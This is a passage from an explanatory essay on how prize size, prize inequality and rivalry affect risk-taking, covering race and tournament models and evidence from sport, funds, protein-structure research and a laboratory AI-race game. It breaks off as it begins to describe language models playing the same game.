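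(1 − *r*)(1 − *r*′) × [*V* + (1/2 + *r* − *r*′)*W*].

The new factor, 1 − *r*′, depends only on the rival's choice and reduces the value of the rents and the prize in the same proportion, so each firm still chooses 0.25. The chance of disaster is now about 44%, and the average payoff falls from 22.5 to about 16.9. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would both choose zero, as in the basic model, but they would gain more from it here.

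The bank in the earlier example became more willing to gamble when a rival might cause a shared disaster because it kept its gain whatever happened later. Here, a firm would lose the prize in a disaster too, which explains the apparent conflict between the two results. A shared disaster makes firms less careful when they can enjoy the gains from risk before it happens.

As in the no-gambling condition, harm to outsiders does not affect the firms' choice, so they would choose 0.25 even if an accident injured millions of people who had no claim on them.

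A firm may instead benefit from its rival's accident. Let the survivor take the prize whenever the other firm fails, even if the other firm was ahead. A firm that avoids an accident now has two ways to win, and its chance of the prize is

(1 − *r*′)(1/2 + *r* − *r*′) + *r*′.

Working through the same steps, the equilibrium risk solves

*r*² − 2.5*r* + 0.5 = *V*/*W*.

With rents of 10 and a prize of 40, firms choose a risk level of about 0.10. This level rises with the prize but stays below 0.22, however large the prize becomes. Firms with no rents choose 0.22, down from 0.5 before. Speed matters less and survival matters more because a firm that comes second can still collect if it survives.

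Each firm's response to its rival's risk also reverses. In the basic model, a firm matches a rival that takes a risk of 0.25. If survivors inherit the prize, the firm's best reply to that rival is a risk of about 0.04, because a reckless rival will quite likely eliminate itself. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes, meaning that when one competitor does more of something, the other prefers to do less.

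Perotti and Suarez analyzed this motive among banks in *Last bank standing* (2002). As Allen and Gale describe the model, two banks share a market and each can lend prudently or speculatively. Speculative loans, like the risky loan in the earlier example, are worse on average but can be better for the owners. Occasionally a shock hits a bank's solvency. A prudent bank always survives it, while a speculative one fails unless its loans have paid well. When one bank fails, the other has the market to itself for a while, and that prospect makes both more prudent.

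The timing of the banks' profits matters. In an earlier version, *Last bank standing* (2001), Perotti and Suarez found that a more concentrated banking market did not reduce speculative lending and might even increase it. But letting a solvent bank take over a failed one, so that the market became temporarily more concentrated, was very effective. Regulators could then admit new banks to limit the harm from reduced competition.

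A reward for surviving can do what a larger prize for finishing first never does in this model, which is to lower risk. Return to the basic race, with rents of 10 and 40 for the winner, and add a separate reward *S* for a firm that avoids an accident when its rival has one. The equilibrium risk becomes

*r* = (*W*/2 − *V*) / (*W* + *S*).

A survivor's reward of 40 halves the risk to 0.125, and one of 160 reduces it to 0.05.

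Such a reward exists only if there is still a market to take over. If one firm's accident frightens customers away from the whole industry, or leads a government to ban the product, the surviving firm may end up worse off. The owners must also expect their rival to fail soon enough for the reward to be useful. If the same disaster destroys both firms, neither receives the reward.

### Cautious owners and unequal firms

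Everything so far assumes that owners care only about their average payoff. Most people are risk-averse, which means they would turn down a fair bet on a large part of their wealth. One way to represent this is to let the owners value money by its square root, so that 100 is worth only twice as much to them as 25. The equilibrium formula still works if *V* is the value they place on keeping their rents and *W* is the additional value they place on winning.

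With this change, firms with rents of 10 take no risk unless the prize is more than eight times their rents, compared with twice before. They choose a risk of zero for a prize of 40 and about 0.07 for a prize of 100. For a prize of 1,000, they choose 0.39 instead of 0.49. With stronger risk aversion, they might take no risk for any prize. This would happen if having both the rents and the prize could never be worth more than three times as much to the owners as having the rents alone.

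Yet risk aversion has no effect on firms without rents. They end up with either the prize or nothing, so even the most cautious owners want the best possible chance of the prize, which still means a risk of 0.5. The same is true of rich firms that would lose all their rents if they lost the race. Having cautious people in charge therefore gives some protection only when a firm has a safe outcome available.

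Many large companies probably act as if they were less risk-averse than their owners. Arrow observed that shareholders can limit their risk by holding small stakes in many companies, and that those who do should want a venture to go ahead whenever its expected return is high enough, even if the outcome is very uncertain. He added that spreading risk tends to weaken people's incentives, as fire insurance weakens the motive to prevent fires. The managers who make the decisions may still be cautious for their own sake, as the bank managers without shares were.

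The firms may also differ in what they have to lose. If a firm's rents are *V* and its rival's are *V*′, the equilibrium in the basic model is

*r* = 1/2 − (2*V* + *V*′) / (3*W*).

A firm's own rents count twice as much as its rival's, but the rival's do count. In a race for a prize of 40 between an established firm with rents of 10 and a newcomer with none, the established firm chooses a risk of about 0.33 and the newcomer about 0.42. The established firm would have chosen 0.25 against a competitor like itself, so the arrival of a rival with nothing to lose has made it less careful. The newcomer, for its part, takes less risk than the 0.5 it would have chosen against another newcomer. It wins about 58% of the time. (A head start would have a similar effect, making the leader somewhat more careful and the laggard less so.)

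Economists have debated a similar question about research spending. Gilbert and Newbery argued in 1982 that an established monopolist has more reason than a challenger to pay for the next invention, and will patent it first to keep the challenger out. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, replied that this result depends on assuming that research is certain to succeed. In her model research may fail, and the incumbent invests less than the challenger because it keeps earning its old profits until somebody succeeds. As a result, the incumbent wins the patent less than half the time.

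The established firm is the less aggressive of the two in the illustration, as in Reinganum, although Reinganum's result concerns research spending rather than accident risk. In the illustration, this holds only if the established firm would keep some of its rents after losing the race. If the newcomer's victory would destroy all of them, both firms choose 0.5.

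## What tournament theory says about prizes and risk

The firms in the model above took risks because cutting corners made them more likely to finish first. A contest can also make an unpredictable method attractive even when that method is no better on average than a reliable one. Economists who study tournaments have worked out which competitors prefer the unpredictable method and how much the prizes affect their choice.

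### Rewards that depend on rank

In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1979) took up the suggestion that pay differs between people much more than one would expect from their output. They analyzed employers who reward workers for their rank instead of their output. In the simplest version, two workers each produce output equal to their effort plus luck. The worker with the higher output gets the winner's reward and the other gets the loser's. The gap between the two rewards is the prize spread, here called *D*.

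A little more effort raises a worker's chance of winning by an amount *g*, which is large when luck matters little and small when it matters a lot. Each worker stops where the gain from a little more effort equals its cost, *c*′:

*g* × *D* = *c*′.

Raising both rewards by the same amount leaves effort unchanged, while widening the gap increases it.

If each competitor's luck follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, a competitor who is ahead by *d* on average wins with probability

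Φ(*d* / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A competitor who is behind has a negative *d*. More variance on either side brings the fraction closer to zero and both competitors' chances closer to one half, which is good news only for the one who is behind.

A laggard whose average performance is one unit below the leader's wins 24% of the time when both have a standard deviation of 1. Raising its own standard deviation to 3 increases its chance to 38% without improving its average. The extra risk would still help if it lowered the laggard's average by up to 1.2 units. The leader benefits from less risk. Removing all the luck from its own performance would raise its chance from 76% to 84% if the laggard's standard deviation stayed at 1, but only from 62% to 63% if the laggard had already raised it to 3.

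*Less Risk, More Effort* (Jacober and Santos-Pinto) credits Bronars (1986) with the first analysis of tournaments in which competitors choose their risk, and with showing that the trailing competitor gambles while the leader plays safe. *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance* (Cabral, 2003) found conditions under which the same pattern holds in a race that never ends. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (Cabral and Anderson), two players receive income continuously, and the amount depends on how far ahead they are, up to some limit. Patient players play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. The limits on income help explain why, since a player near the top has little more to gain and one near the bottom has little more to lose. Allen and Gale's two banks behaved the same way as long as a bank whose market share fell to zero could recover.

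A laggard can also gamble by choosing a different method from the leader's. When two competitors use the same method, their results tend to rise and fall together, so the leader tends to stay ahead whether the method turns out well or badly. If the correlation between their results is 0.9 in the example above, the laggard wins only about 1% of the time. If the laggard switches to an unrelated method that is half a unit worse on average, it is 1.5 units behind instead of 1, but it wins 14% of the time. *Increasing Dominance With No Efficiency Effect* (Cabral, 2000) shows that laggards make this trade in equilibrium, accepting a less promising path to be less correlated with the leader, and that the leader's lead therefore grows on average.

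None of these choices depends on the size of the prize. The laggard wants the best chance of winning, and the same gamble gives it that chance whether the prize is a hundred dollars or a billion. The size matters only if gambling makes the competitor lose something outside the contest, such as existing rents.

### Equal rivals who gamble and work less

Two equal rivals each win half the time however much variance they choose, but Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, showed that more variance becomes attractive when they also choose how hard to work. When results vary widely, a little more work seldom changes who wins, so each rival has less reason to work hard, and if one works less, the other can too.

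Suppose, for example, that the prize spread is 4, an effort of *a* costs *a*²/2, and the rivals see each other's risk before they choose their effort. If both have a standard deviation of 1, each exerts an effort of 1.13 at a cost of 0.64. If one raises its standard deviation to 3, both reduce their effort to 0.50 at a cost of 0.13, and each still wins half the time. The other rival then gains by doing the same, and each one's effort falls to 0.38. Both rivals are now better off than when they started, but the employer gets a third of the work.

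The size of the prize spread doesn't affect risk here, because more luck always saves the rivals some effort. They take the maximum risk for any positive spread. Doubling the spread from 4 to 8 doubles their effort at every level of risk but doesn't change the risk they choose. The spread would matter if the riskier method had its own cost. The first rival to adopt it saves effort worth about 0.5 when the spread is 4 and about 2 when the spread is 8, so a cost of 1 would deter that rival only in the smaller contest.

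Hvide also found a remedy, which is to give the highest prize to the worker with the "most moderate" output. Low risk and high effort can then be an equilibrium. For example, if the employer rewards whoever comes closest to a set standard and two workers both aim at it, a worker with a standard deviation of 3 beats a rival with a standard deviation of 1 only about 20% of the time. Hvide suggested that this could explain some puzzling workplace norms that promote mediocrity, and that the danger of excessive risk could help explain why companies use relative performance in executive pay less than theory recommends.

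Equal rivals behave differently if each believes that it is ahead. Jacober and Santos-Pinto find that overconfident competitors choose low risk, as a real leader would, if their imagined lead is large enough. In the example with a spread of 4, two rivals who each think they are 2 units ahead both keep their standard deviation at 1. They exert an effort of 0.42, slightly more than the realistic pair's 0.38, because with less luck involved, effort has more effect on who wins. If they were even more overconfident, they would feel safe enough to work less than the realistic pair.

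When more than two equal competitors vie for a single prize, each has a direct reason to gamble. If there are ten and each one's results have a standard deviation of 1, each has a 10% chance of winning. A competitor that raises its standard deviation to 3 increases that chance to about 31%. Its chance of finishing last also rises to about 31%, but last place pays the same as second. If instead the top nine received the same reward and only the last got nothing, the same gamble would raise its chance of getting nothing from 10% to about 31%. Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler showed in 2004 that competitors who can choose any symmetric distribution take as much risk as they can when fewer than half of them win, and none when more than half win.

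This advantage could fill an industry with risk-takers even if no competitor changed its behavior. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) uses an evolutionary model to examine the long-standing conjecture that patent races lead to the survival of risk-takers and the extinction of the cautious. Biologists can apply the same reasoning to species in which males compete to reproduce. The examples here suggest that the conjecture's truth depends on the number of rivals, since the competitor with high variance wins three times its share against nine equals but only half the time against one, which is no advantage. Where selection operates, the winners of past races may be bold people who would have taken the same risks for a much smaller prize.

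### Contestants who can choose any gamble

The abrupt switch at one half comes from allowing only symmetric gambles. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) lets contestants choose any distribution of performance that has a given average and never falls below zero, such as one with a small chance of a brilliant result or one with a small chance of a terrible result. In the main version of the model, contestants cannot raise that average by working harder.

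When two contestants compete for one prize and each must average a score of 1, a predictable score is easy to beat. If one always scored exactly 1, the other could score 1.01 with a probability of 99% and zero otherwise, and would win 99% of the time. In equilibrium, both spread their scores evenly between 0 and 2. A score of *x* in that range then wins with probability *x*/2, so each extra unit of performance adds the same amount to the chance of winning, and no other distribution with an average of 1 can do better.

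The same principle applies to larger contests. In a winner-take-all contest with *n* contestants, a score of *x* has to beat all *n* − 1 rivals with probability *x*/*n*. If *F*(*x*) is the chance that one rival scores below *x*, then

*F*(*x*)^(*n* − 1) = *x*/*n*.

The highest score anyone attempts is therefore *n* times the average. With four contestants, half of all scores are below 50% of the average. With ten, half are below 2% of it, and contestants fail almost completely most of the time to get an occasional score several times the average.

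When there are several prizes, contestants respond to what Fang and colleagues call real gains. A prize's real gain is its value minus the value of the lowest prize, which a contestant gets even by coming last. Only each rank's share of the total real gains affects the distribution of performance. Multiplying every prize by ten, or adding a million to each, leaves the shares and therefore the risk unchanged. The top score depends on the winner's share of these gains:

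highest score = average score × number of contestants × winner's share of real gains.

Fang and colleagues prove that a winner-take-all contest, which gives the winner all the real gains, produces the most dispersed performance of any contest with the same number of contestants. An elimination contest, in which everyone except the last receives the same prize, produces the least dispersed performance. Its contestants aim for a result slightly above average and accept a small chance of a very poor one.

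More generally, performance becomes more dispersed whenever real gains become more unequal, which can happen even when the prizes themselves become more equal. Fang and colleagues give an example with four contestants and prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Moving 0.75 from the winner to the worst performer changes the prizes to 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. The winner's share of the real gains is still one half, but the share for second place rises from one third to five twelfths and the share for third place falls from one sixth to one twelfth. The standard deviation of performance increases by about 10%, because paying the worst performer more removes most of the reason to avoid last place.

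Penalties for poor performance can reduce or increase risk-taking. Cutting the reward for last place reduces it, as long as there are at least two different prizes above last place. Extending the penalty to second-to-last place increases risk-taking again, because a contestant heading for a poor result no longer gains anything by finishing second-to-last instead of last.

New entrants also increase risk when the number of good prizes stays the same. Each contestant has to beat more rivals to reach the top, so high scores become more valuable relative to middling ones. Fang and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of prizes, as long as each added place pays what last place paid before.

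### A laboratory test

Fang and colleagues tested these predictions on 336 students at Wuhan University in early 2023. Each student built a probability distribution by placing 100 markers, each representing a 1% chance, on whole numbers from 0 to 50. Each marker used up as many points as the number it was placed on, from a budget of 900, so a student who used the whole budget had an average score of 9. A computer drew a score from each student's distribution, ranked the members of the group and awarded the prizes. Students played 20 rounds in fixed groups of two, four or six, and one randomly chosen round determined their winnings. They earned 82 yuan on average, or about $12.

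| Contest | Rewards, from last to first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four players, winner-take-all | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Four players, steps growing toward the top | 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Four players, equal steps | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Four players, steps shrinking toward the top | 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Four players, elimination | 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
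| Two players, one winner | 10, 370 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Six players, three winners | 10, 10, 10, 370, 370, 370 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

The five four-player contests came out in the predicted order, although two of the differences between adjacent contests were small enough to be chance. Students spread their scores much more widely in the winner-take-all contest than in any other, though somewhat less than the theory predicts. Adding two players to the winner-take-all contest raised the standard deviation of scores from 6.2 to 9.2, as the model predicts.

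The prediction about scale failed. A contest with six players and three winners offers the same odds as one with two players and one winner, but with more players, the score needed to win is easier to predict. Contestants should therefore avoid middling scores and aim either just above the score needed to win or at zero, which increases dispersion. The students did put slightly less weight on scores near 9 in the larger contest, but the standard deviation was 6.0, compared with 6.2 in the smaller one, and the difference was not statistically significant. Fang and colleagues suggest that extreme choices in the smaller contest may be responsible. Students there put 7% of their probability on scores above 18, which they have no reason to attempt under the theory, compared with 3.5% in the larger contest.

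The experiment supports the claims about unequal prizes and new entrants, at least for students who had about an hour to learn an unfamiliar game. It did not test whether the size of the prizes matters, because the total was 400 in every four-player contest and first place paid 370 in every winner-take-all contest.

### A larger prize, a more unequal schedule and more rivals

Fang and colleagues' formula can separate the effects of a larger prize, a more unequal prize schedule and a larger number of rivals, which people often don't distinguish when they say that high stakes encourage risk-taking. The table starts with the equal-step contest from the experiment and changes one feature at a time, keeping the average score at 9.

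| Change | Rewards, from last to first | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 |
| All rewards ten times as large | 100, 700, 1,300, 1,900 | 5.2 |
| Only the last reward raised | 40, 70, 130, 190 | 5.9 |
| Only the first reward doubled | 10, 70, 130, 380 | 6.8 |
| Same total, but winner-take-all | 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 |
| Four more rivals for the same prizes | 10 (five times), 70, 130, 190 | 10.8 |

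Doubling only the first prize increases risk because it gives the winner a larger share of the real gains. The claims are probably easy to confuse because a larger first prize usually makes the schedule more unequal in a contest with several prizes. In a winner-take-all contest, the winner's share cannot rise, so doubling the 370 would leave the standard deviation at 10.2. Similarly, a larger prize had no effect on accident risk in the earlier model when the firms had no rents. Doubling the 370 might still increase risk indirectly by attracting more rivals.

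Effort complicates this a little. In an extension of the model, Fang and colleagues let contestants work harder to raise their average, though each increase is harder than the last. They find that effort depends only on the total real gains per contestant. Larger prizes then raise the average and scale up every score in the same proportion. If the contestants in the first row worked hard enough to raise their average from 9 to 12, the standard deviation would rise from 5.2 to 6.9, but it would stay the same relative to the average.

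In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) also let contestants choose both their effort and any gamble that leaves their average output unchanged. They find that a winner-take-all contest produces the most effort for a wide range of effort costs, and that more unequal prizes tend to raise both output and its variability. An organizer who dislikes variability may therefore want to share the prize money more evenly, even though this would reduce effort somewhat.

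This is a much more favorable view of winner-take-all contests than Hvide's, in which gambling went with low effort. Kim and colleagues point out that earlier models such as his restricted the kinds of gamble available. Timing probably matters too, because contestants in their model choose effort and risk at the same time, so nobody can take a visible gamble first and count on the rival to ease off. In a real race, it may therefore matter whether competitors can see how risky each other's methods are before deciding how hard to work.

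### When variance is dangerous and when it is useful

A contestant may prefer a design with more variable results without preferring one that is more likely to cause accidents. Kim and colleagues use the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, a contest the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held to find the best locomotive design. One entrant, *Cycloped*, ran on horse power and was fairly predictable. *Novelty* was the first tank locomotive (an engine that carries its own water) and could have been extraordinarily powerful or failed spectacularly. *Rocket*, which combined several recent inventions, won. An engineer with a weak conventional design had good reason to try something like *Novelty*, because a breakdown on the track would only lose a contest the engineer would probably have lost anyway. But running an engine at a pressure its boiler might not withstand could have caused an explosion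 that killed people.

The laggard's incentive leads to accidents only when the unpredictable method is also the dangerous one. An untested chemical process may be both, in which case the laggard will be drawn to it and the leader will avoid it. But many dangerous shortcuts have a predictable effect on the race. Suppose that skipping a safety test reliably saves half a unit of time. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 1, skipping the test when the other firm does not raises the laggard's chance of winning from 24% to 36%, or the leader's from 76% to 86%. Both firms have a reason to skip it, so a leader that protects its lead by sticking to proven methods may still be careless about accidents.

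Variance is often welcome in research, where society can use the best result and ignore the rest. If four contestants who each average 1 all played safe, the best result would be 1. In the winner-take-all equilibrium of Fang and colleagues, the best of the four averages about 2.3. Part of the gain comes from having four attempts. The best would average 1.6 even if the four spread their scores only as widely as contestants do in a two-person contest. The rest of the gain comes from the bolder gambles contestants take when they face more rivals.

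Fang and colleagues contrast this with money management, where each fund's clients bear the results of its gambles and more dispersed performance makes risk-averse clients worse off. The damage is greater when everyone depends on the weakest performer. Suppose the four contestants each build one section of a flood barrier, with a single prize for the strongest section. The barrier is only as strong as its weakest section. That section would have a strength of 1 if everyone played safe, but its strength averages about 0.11 in the winner-take-all equilibrium.

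## Evidence from sport, investment funds, science and laboratory experiments

Ideally, a study of whether larger prizes lead competitors to take more risk would observe the same people competing for prizes of different sizes. Few studies come close to this. A direct test requires prizes that differ, but many of the studies that economists cite on this question compare competitors who hold different ranks in one contest or who face different numbers of rivals. A competitor who is behind may gamble more than the leader because of their position alone, since tournament theory predicts that they would make the same gamble for a small prize as for a large one.

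### Contests with different prizes

Prizes in motor racing differ between events. Becker and Huselid (1992), in *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, found that drivers performed better and drove less safely when the gap between the prizes for different places was wider. This is one of the few results that concern the risk of accidents, which can be fatal, and not only variance. But events with wide gaps may differ in other ways, such as their tracks or the drivers they attract.

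Players in poker tournaments know in advance what each place will pay. Lee (2004), in *Prize and Risk-Taking Strategy in Tournaments*, studied professionals on the televised World Poker Tour and found that they adjusted how much risk they took according to the differences between prizes. They responded more strongly to what they could lose than to what they could gain.

Inside a company, the prize may be promotion to chief executive. Kini and Williams (2012), in *Tournament Incentives, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, measured the size of this prize as the gap between the chief executive's pay and that of the executives one level below. Companies with larger gaps had more variable results, spent more on research and carried more debt. The risk could also cause the pay gap, since a company in a volatile business may need to offer its chief executive more.

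All three studies fit the prediction that more unequal rewards increase risk-taking, but they provide little evidence about the effect of raising every reward in the same proportion.

### Competitors who are ahead or behind

Weightlifters announce the weight they will attempt before they lift it, so researchers can observe the risk they intended to take separately from their performance. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that lifters just behind the leaders took the most risk, while the leaders and those far behind took less. Those far behind may have had no realistic chance of a medal, which could explain why they didn't take the most risk, as a simple theory of laggards would predict.

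Mutual funds also compete for rank, because investors tend to move their money to the funds with the best recent results. In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991. Funds that were behind at mid-year then increased the volatility of their returns more than funds that were ahead. In *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Busse (2001) repeated the test with daily instead of monthly returns, and the pattern disappeared. He attributed the earlier result largely to a bias in volatility estimates based on monthly data.

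Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009) offered a way to reconcile such conflicting results in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives, and Managerial Risk Taking*. When fund managers had little reason to fear for their jobs, those who were behind at mid-year took more risk to catch up. When dismissal was a serious danger, they took less risk than the leaders, much as a bank's owners take less risk when they have a valuable franchise to lose.

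Having something to defend can also make competitors less careful. In *Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament*, Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007) studied crashes in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. Drivers crashed more often when several rivals were close enough in the season's standings to overtake them, and the threat of being overtaken mattered more than the opportunity to move up. The firms in the earlier model were also less careful when losing the race would mean losing their existing business.

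### The race to solve protein structures

Scientists who want credit for a discovery usually have to publish it first. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies how this affects the quality of research in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. These shapes help explain how proteins function and how drugs might act on them. The usual method is to grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and fit a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Researchers get better results at each step if they spend more time on it.

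In Hill and Stein's model, two scientists may be working on the same project. Each first decides how much to invest in starting it, and a larger investment makes success more likely. A scientist who succeeds then decides how long to work before publishing, without knowing whether the other has started or how far along the other is.

Let *P* be the project's potential, meaning how much credit a perfect result would bring, and let *Q*(*m*) be the share of that potential the scientist achieves by working for a time *m*. The first to publish receives a share *a* of the credit and the second receives a smaller share *b*. If *π* is the scientist's chance of being first and *ρ* is the discount rate, the project is worth

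*P* × *Q*(*m*) × e^(−*ρm*) × [*πa* + (1 − *π*)*b*].

More time raises *Q* but lowers *π* and delays the reward. *P* multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect the best choice of *m* if the chance of facing a rival stays the same. A more important project increases what the scientist gains both from finishing first and from doing the work well. This resembles the earlier result that firms with no rents take the same risk for any prize.

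Scientists invest more in starting projects with high potential, so each is more likely to face a rival working on the same project. When they race, both publish sooner and do worse work.

The next table illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose quality is *m* / (1 + *m*), with *m* in years, and the discount rate is 10% a year. A rival, if there is one, is equally likely to have started at any time from a year earlier to a year later.

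| Chance that a rival is in the race | Time and quality if the second team gets half as much credit | Time and quality if the second team gets nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 years, 73% | 2.7 years, 73% |
| 50% | 1.6 years, 61% | 1.1 years, 52% |
| 100% | 1.1 years, 52% | 0.6 years, 37% |

Teams rush more when the reward is more unequal, just as contestants take more risk in tournament theory. Hill and Stein do not treat these races as winner-take-all, because their earlier research on priority races indicated that the second team also gets some of the credit. Their evidence therefore concerns a contest with less unequal rewards than the one in the last column.

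### Measuring a project's importance before anyone solves it

Hill and Stein measured each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts that researchers could have known before they started, including the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and the number of papers already published about it. Actual citations would be a poor measure of potential because they partly reflect how well the scientists did the work. Hill and Stein used a statistical method called LASSO to select the useful predictors from more than 4,000 candidates. The predicted percentile for citations in the first three years accounted for about 18% of the variation in actual percentiles.

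Hill and Stein could also measure quality separately from importance. The Protein Data Bank, a public repository of structures, calculates or checks several scores for how detailed the experimental data are and how well the proposed model fits them. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into an index. They measured speed as the time from the X-ray experiment to the deposit of the finished structure. This leaves out growing the crystal, which can be the longest step.

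Their sample contained 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before, of which 16,215 came from ordinary university and industry laboratories. Among these, they compared projects at the 90th and 10th percentiles of potential:

- The high-potential projects were 3.8 percentage points more likely to end in a race between teams, compared with a rate of about 6% for low-potential projects.
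- Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, a reduction of 11%.
- Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein allowed for the size of the protein because important proteins might be harder to solve. This reduced the estimated effect on quality by only about 10%, even though size strongly predicts quality. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, because careless scientists might prefer famous problems. In that comparison, the difference in quality shrank to about 0.5 standard deviations but remained clear, and the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

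Scientists worked faster but did lower-quality work where the stakes were higher. This comparison cannot separate the direct effect of a larger reward from the effect of more rivals, because important projects both offer larger rewards and attract more rivals.

### Scientists who gain less from being first

Structural-genomics consortia are publicly funded groups that solve the structures of many proteins so that other researchers can use the results. They have less reason to compete to be first, and they published papers on only 19% of their structures in the sample, compared with 83% for other laboratories. If important proteins were hard to solve well for some reason unrelated to competition, the consortia should have had the same trouble.

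The consortia's structures were about 0.26 standard deviations lower in quality for high-potential proteins than for low-potential ones. The drop was about 0.4 standard deviations larger for the other laboratories, and this difference is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. The consortia also spent nearly two months longer on high-potential proteins than on low-potential ones, while the other laboratories spent less time on them. For low-potential proteins, the two groups' structures were of about the same quality.

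This comparison comes closest in the data to varying the prize while holding the project fixed, because being first is worth less to a consortium. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, since the consortia may care somewhat about being first. But other differences between the groups could make it an overestimate. Consortia tend to solve smaller proteins and have larger teams, which might help them most on the projects where others struggle.

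Hill and Stein found almost no direct link between quality and races that actually took place. They attribute this to scientists reacting to the races they fear, most of which never happen, which makes actual races a noisy measure of competitive pressure. They also compared human proteins with those of other organisms, because the medical value of human proteins attracts more rivals. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and the estimates imply that this difference was associated with about two months less work and quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. The comparison identifies the effect of competition only if human proteins do not differ in quality for any other reason.

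Researchers used a survey experiment to vary the stakes and the competition separately. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results and received 309 complete replies. Those told that it would probably appear in a leading journal put the chance of a rival at 72% on average, compared with 57% among those told to expect a lesser journal. In a second question, respondents told that a rival was very unlikely expected to take 17 months to finish, compared with 11 months among those told that one was very likely.

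The second group planned to take a third less time but to do only 3.4% fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit to cutting corners. They may also have expected to work longer hours or drop parts of the project that the survey didn't ask about, in which case researchers who race to finish sooner need not be proportionately more careless.

Hill and Stein put the same questions to scientists in other fields and received 8,237 replies in all. In every field, respondents expected to finish sooner when a rival was likely, and in most they planned fewer checks. The link between a project's importance and expected competition was unusually strong in structural biology, where researchers largely agree on which proteins matter. In a less well understood field, scientists may not know which question will prove valuable, in which case a large reward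 would attract fewer rivals.

Later teams solved many of the same proteins again, which closed about three-quarters of the gap in quality that Hill and Stein attributed to racing. But improving a structure generally means growing new crystals and starting again, which typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein estimated that researchers had spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion on such improvements since 1971. The first team could have done the job properly for less money, but it would have risked losing the credit.

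### A laboratory race with safe and unsafe choices

In a laboratory, researchers can set the exact benefit and possible harm of a shortcut. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited people online and paired them to play companies racing to develop a technology. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

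Each player earned 1 point in a round if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared it. Only a winner or tied player could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the proportion of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

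These rules give players a strong reason to defect from a safe race. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the maximum risk is 90%. If both players always choose Safe, they tie and receive 59 points each. If one of them instead chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins the whole prize, with a 10% risk of a setback, and averages about 99 points. But if both always choose Unsafe, they tie and average only 6.8 points each. With a maximum risk of 10%, they would average about 61, slightly more than if both always chose Safe.

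Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses before the experiment, and the results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the 338 participants in the main regressions chose Unsafe 56.4% of the time at 90% and 55.8% at 60%. They also expected players' general attitudes to risk to predict their choices, but players' choices in a separate task, where they picked one of six gambles, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

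The 10% version came later, and players in it chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. The difference from the 60% version was significant in simple comparisons but not in the main regressions, which controlled for players' characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of players in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the difference in the simple comparisons may partly reflect who took part.

After these disappointing results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for patterns in how each race developed. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so. In one of the main regressions, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had chosen Unsafe. The association was weaker, and narrowly missed statistical significance, in a regression that allowed some pairs to be more inclined to choose Unsafe than others.

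The finding in the paper's title is more fragile. In the most detailed regression, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, provided that both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This result was only just significant, and it was not significant without information about players' first choices. A simpler regression gave weak evidence of the opposite, that players who were ahead chose Unsafe more often. Choosing Unsafe is also how a player gets ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of being ahead from a player's existing habit of choosing Unsafe. Nobody had registered this hypothesis in advance, so testing it requires a new experiment.

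The prize was 100 points in every version, so the experiment did not test whether a larger prize leads to more Unsafe choices. It varied the penalty instead, and even raising the maximum penalty from 60% to 90% had no visible effect. Earlier contest experiments are more relevant to the effect of prizes. Fernández Domingos and Han summarize them as showing that people often take more risk when the contest is closer to winner-take-all or when they are unlikely to win, though the results depend on the rules and the participants.

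### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, play the same game. They kept the prize at 100 points and used the same three levels of maximum risk. The main comparison used 60 players from each model.

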